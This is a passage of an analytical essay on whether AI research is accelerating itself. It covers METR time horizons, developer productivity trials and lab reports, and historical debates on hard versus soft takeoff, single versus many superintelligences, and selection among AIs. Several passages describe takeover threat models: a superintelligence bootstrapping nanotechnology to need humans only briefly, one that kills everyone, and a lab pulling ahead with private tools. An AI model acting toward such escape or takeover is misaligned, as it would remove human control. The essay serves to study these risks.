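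In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version of its time-horizon measurements with more long tasks. The revision raised the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the top model at the time, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports a bigger change in the trend since 2023, with the estimated doubling time falling from 165 days to 131, although the overall trend since 2021 stayed similar.

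A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* starts the trend in 2024 and finds tenfold growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

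The doubling time shrank, as a closing loop predicts, but some of the change comes from how it was measured. With the old tasks, the doubling time was already 165 days if the trend started in 2023 instead of 2019. Switching to the new tasks shortened it by another fifth over the same period, about as much as three rounds of the weak loop would. METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the central figure.

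*METR time horizons now 10x year* also offers an explanation that needs no feedback loop. Laboratories had recently begun to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. They could increase that computing power very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it made up a sizable share, it could grow only as fast as the budget. The post therefore forecast that the trend would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

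Another problem with measuring AI by time horizon is that a system that could finish any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, even though its abilities were finite. If AI is going to reach that point, the doubling time has to shrink beforehand, whether people or AI systems do the research. A curve that bends upwards is therefore weaker evidence of self-improvement in time horizons than it would be in a measure of efficiency.

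### The falling cost of a given score

Cost has a more natural unit. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, halving in a little over three months. The rate varies widely between cases. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

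Earlier estimates varied just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

A single rate is not enough to tell whether the fall is speeding up. The closest thing to an earlier measurement is the figure Eth and Davidson used for the years from late 2021, a halving every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Going from tenfold to 13-fold a year would be a modest acceleration if the two methods were comparable, but nobody has shown that they are.

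Some of the saving also comes from chips that are better suited to running AI agents, not from better AI research. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average chip became about 1.8 times better suited to this work.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with a new model in October, assesses the risks of AI doing machine-learning research. Google DeepMind tracked its own progress and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

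Decrypt's news article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The last figure, 88 per cent, is a poor measure of how much human work each change took. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that by September AI was completing 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes. Only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge a change into the shared code were "fully autonomous", which meant that a person had given instructions fewer than three times. The remaining 88 per cent includes changes that people largely rewrote as well as changes where someone typed three short corrections.

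Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the finding. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He also credited it for the faster launch schedule, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

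The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping researchers design, train and debug its successors, and he did not claim that this process ran by itself. Four releases in five weeks also reflect the release schedule more than the rate of improvement, since the models were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. And progress could stay on trend even with AI as a major factor. If AI research is getting harder, as chip design did, AI's help may be part of why the index keeps rising steadily.

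The situation may also have changed since the October assessment, which could not have covered the three later models. The assessment is still better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's statement, because it drew on a capability index while he gave a general impression. Neither source is disinterested, since a company has commercial reasons to present its progress as fast in an interview and reasons to find in a safety assessment that its research is not accelerating out of control.

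The index's steadiness is striking given how quickly AI took over the coding. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code across Google as a whole rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026. If coding had been holding research back, this change should have shown up in the index.

### Trials with software developers

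Controlled trials can measure how much time AI coding tools save. In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked recruited programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8 per cent faster than those who didn't. However, the trial covered only one small, self-contained program, written from scratch.

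METR's trial was much closer to ordinary work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in large, mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

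The estimate is imprecise because the study had so few developers. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers also knew their code extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and they used tools from early 2025 that are now several generations old. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed has held up better than the rest of the result.

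METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). In February METR (2026) called these data an unreliable signal. More and more developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and Dubach reports that between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI probably helped most.

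*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25 per cent for the developer who seemed to gain most. This suggests that the tasks missing from the experiment matter, but the reanalysis cannot recover them. METR itself judged that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

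Nobody has run a comparable trial with the agents of late 2026, and it may no longer be possible to find developers who will let random assignment decide whether they can use AI, so researchers have turned to other methods. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the *value* of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. The gain in value is smaller because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which are worth less than the work they would have done anyway. The first trial is also a reason to discount both estimates.

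Epoch AI examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work. If these estimates are right, some engineers now produce code faster than anyone could by hand, though this does not show how valuable the code was.

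### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose the most optimistic of these figures are right. Research still speeds up by less than coding does, because coding is only part of the work. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code makes up 25 to 35 per cent of software development. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if AI could also do much of the remaining work.

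| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 35% | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If coding takes up 30 per cent of a project's time, and AI writes 90 per cent of the code instantly while people write the rest at their old speed, the project goes 1.37 times as fast. If people also have to check and repair the AI's code, and this makes their non-coding work take 20 per cent longer, the speedup falls to 1.15 times. If it makes that work take 39 per cent longer, the gain disappears.

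These numbers are only illustrative, because Dubach's share is for software development in general and nobody knows the right one for AI research. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. When writing code takes almost no time, they can try ideas that would once have taken too long to program, so the true gain could be larger. But computing power still limits how many they can test.

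### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI has published the most detail about how its researchers now spend their time. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

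Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, and fewer people asked colleagues for technical help.

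These figures don't measure research progress directly. An hour of an agent's running time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's, and OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly, which would have allowed more experiments with or without agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

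An episode from August suggests how scarce computing power is. After early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers working on other models, who evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

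AI agents are better at some research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI gave in November. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Huxiu puts the share of code written by AI at between 80 and 90 per cent at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, treats recursive self-improvement as a near-term danger. On 30 November he proposed that US law should freeze newly trained breakthrough models for 60 to 90 days, during which a laboratory could not use them to develop their successors. This would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. The proposal is evidence of what Amodei expects, but it does not measure how much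 AI has sped up Anthropic's research so far.

### AI agents as researchers

Humans are part of the bottleneck in all these cases, so experiments in which agents do the research themselves are especially informative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

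This is a real research result and goes beyond helping people write code, but the conditions suited the agents. Someone had already identified each failure and found a way to score it, and experiments on small models cost little, so agents could try many methods and keep the ones that worked. Much of AI research consists of deciding what to measure, or finding out whether a method still works on a model that costs too much to train twice. Models did less well in Epoch AI's November test, which used real tasks from the organization's own work. None of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees.

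If agents are good at problems with a clear score and cheap experiments, they should already be speeding up progress on public problems of that kind. In August METR (2026) looked for such a speedup in several long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. These included nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and a similar contest using CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Language models contributed to some of the records in both contests, but none of the efforts METR examined showed a clear change in the rate of progress. The discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics, by contrast, had visibly sped up.

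METR found this puzzling. In January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported using a simple model, at trivial cost, to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, and METR would have expected such a method to speed up progress generally. Contestants may have already found the easy improvements, so that AI's help only made up for the growing difficulty of the remaining ones. That would be a small-scale example of r close to 1, but the records do not show how much effort went into each improvement.

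## Fast and local or slow and widespread: how the change would arrive

If AI research begins to accelerate, it could do so inside one laboratory or across a whole industry. The growth equation covers both cases because it has no term for who owns the researchers. Asking whether the change will be smooth or explosive therefore combines three separate questions: how long the transition takes, how many people or projects start it, and how many superintelligences exist afterwards.

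### Spike and swell

Clemmensen distinguished fast, local change from slow, widespread change on the Extropians list on 9 May 1998, in an argument with Sandberg. He called his own view the "spike" and Sandberg's the "swell".

| | Spike (Clemmensen) | Swell (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| How long the transition takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Who starts it | One person, or at most a few | A large part of the research community, perhaps all of society |
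| Superintelligences afterwards | One, possibly containing people who seem to act independently | Many |

Sandberg replied the same day that this was a good summary, though he left open the possibility that some minds would merge into collective ones.

Clemmensen and Sandberg also agreed on how their scenarios differed. Both had in mind people using computers to become more intelligent, not a machine working alone. In a spike, one improvement makes a person and a computer so much more capable that they quickly find the next, even in a different field. In a swell, each improvement helps, but not enough to replace specialists. Suppose a group invents a better interface between people and computers. In Clemmensen's scenario, the same group could use it to make a breakthrough in computer networking, and then use that breakthrough to go further. In Sandberg's, networking specialists would adopt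 the interface and make the breakthrough.

Sandberg's reason was that learning a field takes time. If a hardware problem calls for nanotechnology, it may be quicker to give the new tool to trained nanotechnologists than to learn nanotechnology oneself. He thought a spike required tools that raise general intelligence, but that most tools would mainly improve particular skills.

Clemmensen conceded that the historical evidence favoured the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all made people more capable, and none had led to a spike. He answered that a spike can happen only once, so its absence until now is weak evidence. That is true, but the case for a spike then depends almost entirely on the claim about general intelligence. Today's language models give that claim some support. One model can write software, check a training run and grade mathematics, so learning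 a new field is much less of an obstacle for a machine than for the people Sandberg had in mind. But building those models took large organizations rather than one person with a clever idea.

The answers in each column of the table fit together naturally, but other combinations are possible. A ten-year transition could end with a single superintelligence if one project kept a small lead and used it to gain more resources every year, and a transition of a few weeks could produce many if the decisive step was simple and everyone learned of it at once.

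### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. The terms describe duration, although people often use "hard" to mean that a single project makes this transition alone.

In September 1998 Vinge sent the Extropians list his ranking of the possibilities, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", by which he seems to have meant networks of a great many small processors. The second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. The enhancement of human intelligence, which might develop slowly and then explode, tied for third with "Metaman", in which society and its machines gradually grow into a superhuman organism. He expected Metaman to bring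 a very gentle takeoff, and recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference thought it had happened centuries ago.

Vinge's favourite scenario is as fast as Clemmensen's but widespread, because it takes place across a network. In his replies to Hanson's commenters, Vinge described another mixed scenario, which he feared might be "a real extinction event". Two states each have a military project to build a superhuman mind, and both believe that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and they take very big risks in the final hours. In this case a hard takeoff is more dangerous because the rivals are close together.

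Hanson considered timing the central issue. On 7 September he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginably capable over a billion years. Vinge was suggesting that this would take only a few years, and Hanson wanted an argument for it. He read Vinge as claiming that faster thinking would bring faster progress. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress.

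Yudkowsky estimated that the singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first mind with superhuman scientific abilities. On 17 September Hanson asked him which earlier growth processes he would accept as comparisons, and listed candidates from the evolution of the biosphere to the growth of cities. Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course." He hypothesized that a mind around five times as intelligent as a human would very quickly develop nanotechnology and use it to reach billions of times human intelligence.

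Hanson objected the next day that it was unclear what a multiple of human power meant, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can earn, and speed by economic growth. Yudkowsky had already written that he neither knew nor cared about "very rapid world economic growth". The two men were still using different measures ten years later.

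Hanson thought that past breakthroughs had raised growth rates without causing sudden jumps in level. When a new method speeds up growth, competitors can see it working while its effects are still small and have some time to copy it, whereas a jump in level may put the method's owner far ahead before anyone else notices.

### Max More's Surge

In Hanson's 1998 collection, More doubted that the world would change within weeks even if a mind well beyond human level appeared suddenly. The superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would keep working at their own pace. It would have to do physical experiments and wait for the results. Unless advanced nanotechnology and robots already existed, someone would also have to build whatever it designed.

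More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and his precedent was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had only recently begun to rise visibly, as companies reorganized their work around them. He thought one or a few superintelligences would not accelerate the economy much. If many appeared, it would probably be because people and machines had become better integrated, and the new abilities would then spread through an economy full of enhanced people and capable corporations.

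In the same collection, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that anyone who leapt ahead would still have physical needs, and would have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power. Vinge disagreed because he thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind.

Yudkowsky suggested that if a superhuman mind could solve certain research problems, an existing machine that makes proteins from DNA might be enough to produce the first self-copying nanomachine. A scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms, might also be enough, and one was already accessible over the internet. The superintelligence would then need human help only briefly.

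This reply depends on a technology that Yudkowsky admitted he could not visualize, and he took Drexler's word for what it could do. The reply also assumes that a sufficiently clever designer could get the first nanomachine right without a long series of experiments, which More doubted. Ordinary factories and robots could also free a superintelligence from its partners, but building enough of them would take years, and other people would see it happening.

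### The 2008 debate

Ten years later the main question was whether one team could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about it on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities. Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

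Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself so that its toolmakers become more and more productive, and it stays closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

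The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of his century years before almost anyone else. But his team's tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs should be an exception.

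Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting" because a better computer mouse doesn't improve the brain that has to design the next one, whereas a self-improving AI would change the part of itself that does the inventing.

Speed mattered less than it had in 1998. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week, and guessed that this meant growth of twenty orders of magnitude. That is 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. The same growth over two years would require a doubling every 11 days, which is within the range of a week to a month that Hanson expected for the next growth mode.

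Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about where the growth would happen, which Hanson called "the real sticking point". Hanson forecast growth across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky forecast it in one system. Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture, or most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates. If content matters most, and developers follow common standards, they can share it and the whole industry grows together. A project would need many powerful insights into architecture in quick succession to leave everyone else behind. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough.

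Yudkowsky expected AIs to have great difficulty trading knowledge. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, with thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Translation would be harder still if their architectures differed. A programmer writing a new AI system in 2008 might import a database of examples, but could not buy ready-made understanding. An AI could also use an improvement to its own code much more easily than it could sell it to an AI with different code. Gains would therefore stay with the AI that made them and compound there.

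Hanson answered that AI researchers neglect compatibility and sharing because they are more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. To limit inequality, he suggested that developers who feared a competitor would succeed first could buy shares in one another or agree to share some kinds of information.

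Yudkowsky doubted that people would benefit even if AIs did trade with one another. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country that could not adopt any of the new technologies. A widespread takeoff might therefore leave people as far behind as a local one.

### Historical cases and later events

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which historical cases were relevant. Hanson pointed out that all life on Earth seems to descend from one form that eliminated every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry had far less unequal results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky considered farming too small a change to compare with self-improving AI, and instead cited the first self-copying molecule and the human brain as precedents.

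In both of Yudkowsky's cases, the losers could not copy the winner. Chimpanzees, for example, could not acquire human brains by studying them. But hunters could take up farming, and manufacturers could imitate a rival's machines. AI developers resemble the manufacturers as long as people do most of the research, since researchers change jobs, publish papers and study competing products. The comparison gets weaker if the improvements come from an AI that nobody outside one company can examine.

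Later events have counted against some of Hanson's views about AI. In 2008 he still defended Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Yudkowsky was obviously right about Cyc, and that Hanson had partly conceded by 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is many tools that are not fully general. A language model that does hundreds of different jobs fits poorly with this view.

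Yudkowsky's picture of progress has problems too. In December 2008 he described a path on which researchers use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own design. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise, and wrote that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Progress since then has looked a lot like this path. He also expected that such an AI would not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. AI systems now exceed very smart people at some tasks, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, though it doesn't refute it, because people still direct the work.

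Content has also proved easier to trade than he expected. Developers now routinely build new AI agents around a language model that another company trained, which is close to buying ready-made understanding. But they usually buy the use of the model, not the methods that produced it, so this trade spreads abilities faster than it spreads the means of improving them.

### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test to distinguish slow from fast takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly five times the average between 2000 and 2019.

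Even a "slow" change could happen quickly. If the growth rate rises exponentially from that recent average, output passes Christiano's test as long as the growth rate takes at least a little over a year to double. In the fastest case that still passes, the economy would begin its first one-year doubling only about four years after the growth rate started to rise.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before the best one. A slightly worse AI would already be extremely valuable, so companies would build and use it, and it would speed up growth. By the time extremely powerful AI arrived, the world would already be changing very fast.

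In his comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He accepted that there would be earlier versions, but denied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology would have even 10 per cent of the impact. He gave two examples: the first nuclear reactor was of little practical use even an hour before it became critical, and chimpanzees have most of the design of a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

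Christiano had already argued that the leap from chimpanzees to humans tells us little about companies that work directly towards usefulness and have every reason to sell the intermediate versions, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves something about how minds can be designed, since a fairly small number of genetic changes opened up many new abilities at once. He argued that AI developers might come across a similar change before their weaker systems had much effect on the economy.

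Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and reluctance would hold those weaker systems back. If scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, an AI that does it in an hour saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from approval and manufacturing. Max More had argued from similar delays that a superintelligence would change the world gradually. Yudkowsky concluded instead that output could stay on its old course until an AI could bypass the institutions altogether.

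Broader evidence on sudden technological jumps is mixed. Katja Grace and her team examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they might contain a jump, and found ten large, well-supported ones. Some came from crossing a threshold. For example, the first aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic non-stop was already much faster than any ship. Nuño Sempere, who tried to survey technologies without selecting for jumps, estimated that 24 per cent had one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the chance of a jump in AI should be lower, perhaps 5 per cent, partly because nothing in the field resembled the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons.

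AI since 2021 has mostly developed as Christiano described, with companies selling one imperfect system after another. But, as Yudkowsky predicted, economic growth in the richest countries still shows little sign of accelerating. The test cannot yet show which of them is right, and it measures only how long the change takes, not how widely it is spread. World output could double over four years while a single company came to own most of it.

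### Leads and imitation

In his contribution to Hanson's 1998 collection, Sandberg considered what determines how unequal the outcome is. If a technology gives its first users an advantage, they are more likely to get the next one early too, and exponential growth then makes the differences between groups grow exponentially. Trade, publication and imitation reduce those differences. One small group could become totally dominant if growth outpaced the spread of knowledge. He noted that the spread had been getting faster, citing mobile phones in Sweden, which had gone from a toy of the rich to an ordinary possession in about ten years.

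The same lead in time gives a developer a larger advantage when growth is faster. The table compares a leading developer with a rival that follows the same path six months later.

| Time that ability takes to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 131 days | 2.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | 8,000 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

The second row uses METR's doubling time for time horizons since 2023. A developer six months behind is still a serious competitor at that pace, but might not be at the pace Hanson expects of the next growth mode. His forecast of fast growth without a single winner therefore requires imitation to speed up too. If rivals could copy an advance in two weeks, the leader's advantage at a doubling time of one week would be only fourfold.

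In 2026, AI writes most of the code at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so three competitors have reached a similar stage of automated coding at about the same time. This doesn't show whose models are best, and a company could be keeping a stronger one private.

Published methods spread quickly. Researchers had built several variants of the Darwin Gödel Machine by the year after it appeared. AI abilities also get cheaper quickly. If the cost of reaching a given test score keeps falling at the rate Epoch AI measured, many organizations may be able to afford in two years what only a few can afford now.

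Staying in front gets more expensive, however, because the leading laboratories keep multiplying their spending on computing. In the present field, the transition would therefore most likely begin in a handful of very large companies. That is far more people than the one inventor in Clemmensen's 1998 answer and far fewer than the whole society in Sandberg's.

A company could also pull ahead of its competitors by keeping its best research tools private. If a system such as OpenAI's automated research intern speeds up only its owner's research, the owner would be following something like UberTool's plan, and competitors could not copy the system from a published paper. The risk of one company pulling ahead grows with r, because the gains from a private tool would compound when r is higher.

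### How many powers remain

Competition depends on how many separate groups can defend their own resources and act against one another's wishes, and this can differ from the number of superintelligences. A company could run a million copies of one model that all pursue the same aims, and Clemmensen's single superintelligence might contain people who only appear to act for themselves.

If a takeoff leaves only one such power, its aims largely determine what happens next, since no rival can punish it for wasting resources or changing slowly. If several remain, each has to keep up with the others or risk losing what it has. The powers that are best at surviving and copying themselves could then become more common, whatever anyone intended.

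## Whether natural selection continues among superhuman minds

If several powers survive a takeoff, they may compete, but natural selection also requires that they differ in traits that affect how well they copy themselves, and that their copies inherit those traits. Contributors to the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists disagreed about whether superhuman minds would meet these conditions.

### The conditions for selection

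In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference. None of these conditions requires genes or bodies, so software can meet them.

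Price's equation measures how strongly selection acts. In the version that Harris (2026) uses in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next by

covariance(relative fitness, trait) + average change from parent to offspring

An individual's fitness is its number of offspring, and its relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average. In the Price equation, the covariance between relative fitness and a trait is the part of the trait's change due to selection. If half of a population has a trait that brings 1 per cent more offspring, selection raises its share from 50 to about 50.25 per cent in one generation. If everyone has the trait, the covariance is zero because there is no variation to select from. The equation's other term covers whatever makes offspring differ from their parents on average,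 such as mutation, learning or deliberate redesign.

Software minds could meet the heredity condition better than any animal, since they can copy themselves exactly, along with everything they have learned. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that many of today's AI systems already carry updates into later interactions, which involves selection and inheritance even if a system cannot change its own update procedure.

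Variation is less certain. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reserves the term "units of evolution" for replicators whose heredity is slightly inexact. Among perfect copiers, selection can favour one existing type over another but cannot produce a new one.

### Hanson's population and Yudkowsky's single mind

Hanson expected selection to act on AIs as it had on humans. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted on 10 September 1998, Hanson wrote that AIs would have "genes", meaning whatever codes for their structure, and that structures that reproduced more would pass more of their genes to future AIs. He allowed that this evolution might be Lamarckian, with AIs passing on improvements they had acquired. He argued that human culture already changes this way, because a culture can choose to change what adults teach the young.

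Yudkowsky replied that if "Lamarckian evolution" could apply to a single entity, the term would cover every form of improvement. An AI that does not reproduce and has no random mutations is not evolving in the biologist's sense. He planned to use evolution inside his seed AI, in processes small enough to have a large breeding population. But he thought programmers would have the computing power to build one self-enhancing AI well before they could run a thousand evolving ones.

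Yudkowsky was right that natural selection would not act on a single mind, because it has no rivals. But Lewontin's conditions for selection do not require random mutation. If a thousand companies deliberately design a thousand different AIs, and customers copy some more than others, selection is acting on those designs. Hanson's claim was about a population like this, so it depends on whether many independent AIs exist, which the two men also disagreed about in their argument over takeoff.

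### Leitl's ecology

Later in 1998 Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, defended a much more biological picture, in which the best possible computing hardware would support an ecology of programs, from simple self-copiers to godlike minds, all competing for room. Yudkowsky concluded that he and Leitl started from incompatible assumptions, and listed three for each side.

| Subject | Leitl, as Yudkowsky understood him | Yudkowsky |
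|---|---|---|
| Competition | Many entities have conflicting goals, and some may try to destroy or consume others | Goals converge on objective values, so nobody competes |
| Evolution | Nearly always the best way to make something robust and efficient | The best method available without intelligence, and far inferior to a superintelligence |
| Designed systems | Always fragile, because the failure of one part destroys the whole | Fragile when humans design them, because humans are slow and attend to one thing at a time |

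Leitl argued that minds that share a piece of code also share its flaws. One bug could kill them all, and any mind with its own version of the code would then take over their resources. He also thought a civilization of identical minds would be unstable, because a chance change in one could spread through the rest "like a brush fire".

Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of attacks that arise by mutation grows only as the logarithm of computing power, so the defences need to grow no faster. For example, it takes about 10^30 random trials to hit on a particular sequence of 100 bits, and a thousand times as many to hit on one of 110 bits.

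This calculation applies to blind search in a single step. Natural selection can reach much more complex results if each intermediate form survives and spreads, because each search then starts from the last success. Yudkowsky's argument also excludes deliberate attacks, since he did not believe that minds with converging goals would make any. If their goals remain in conflict, intelligent attackers are a greater danger than mutations.

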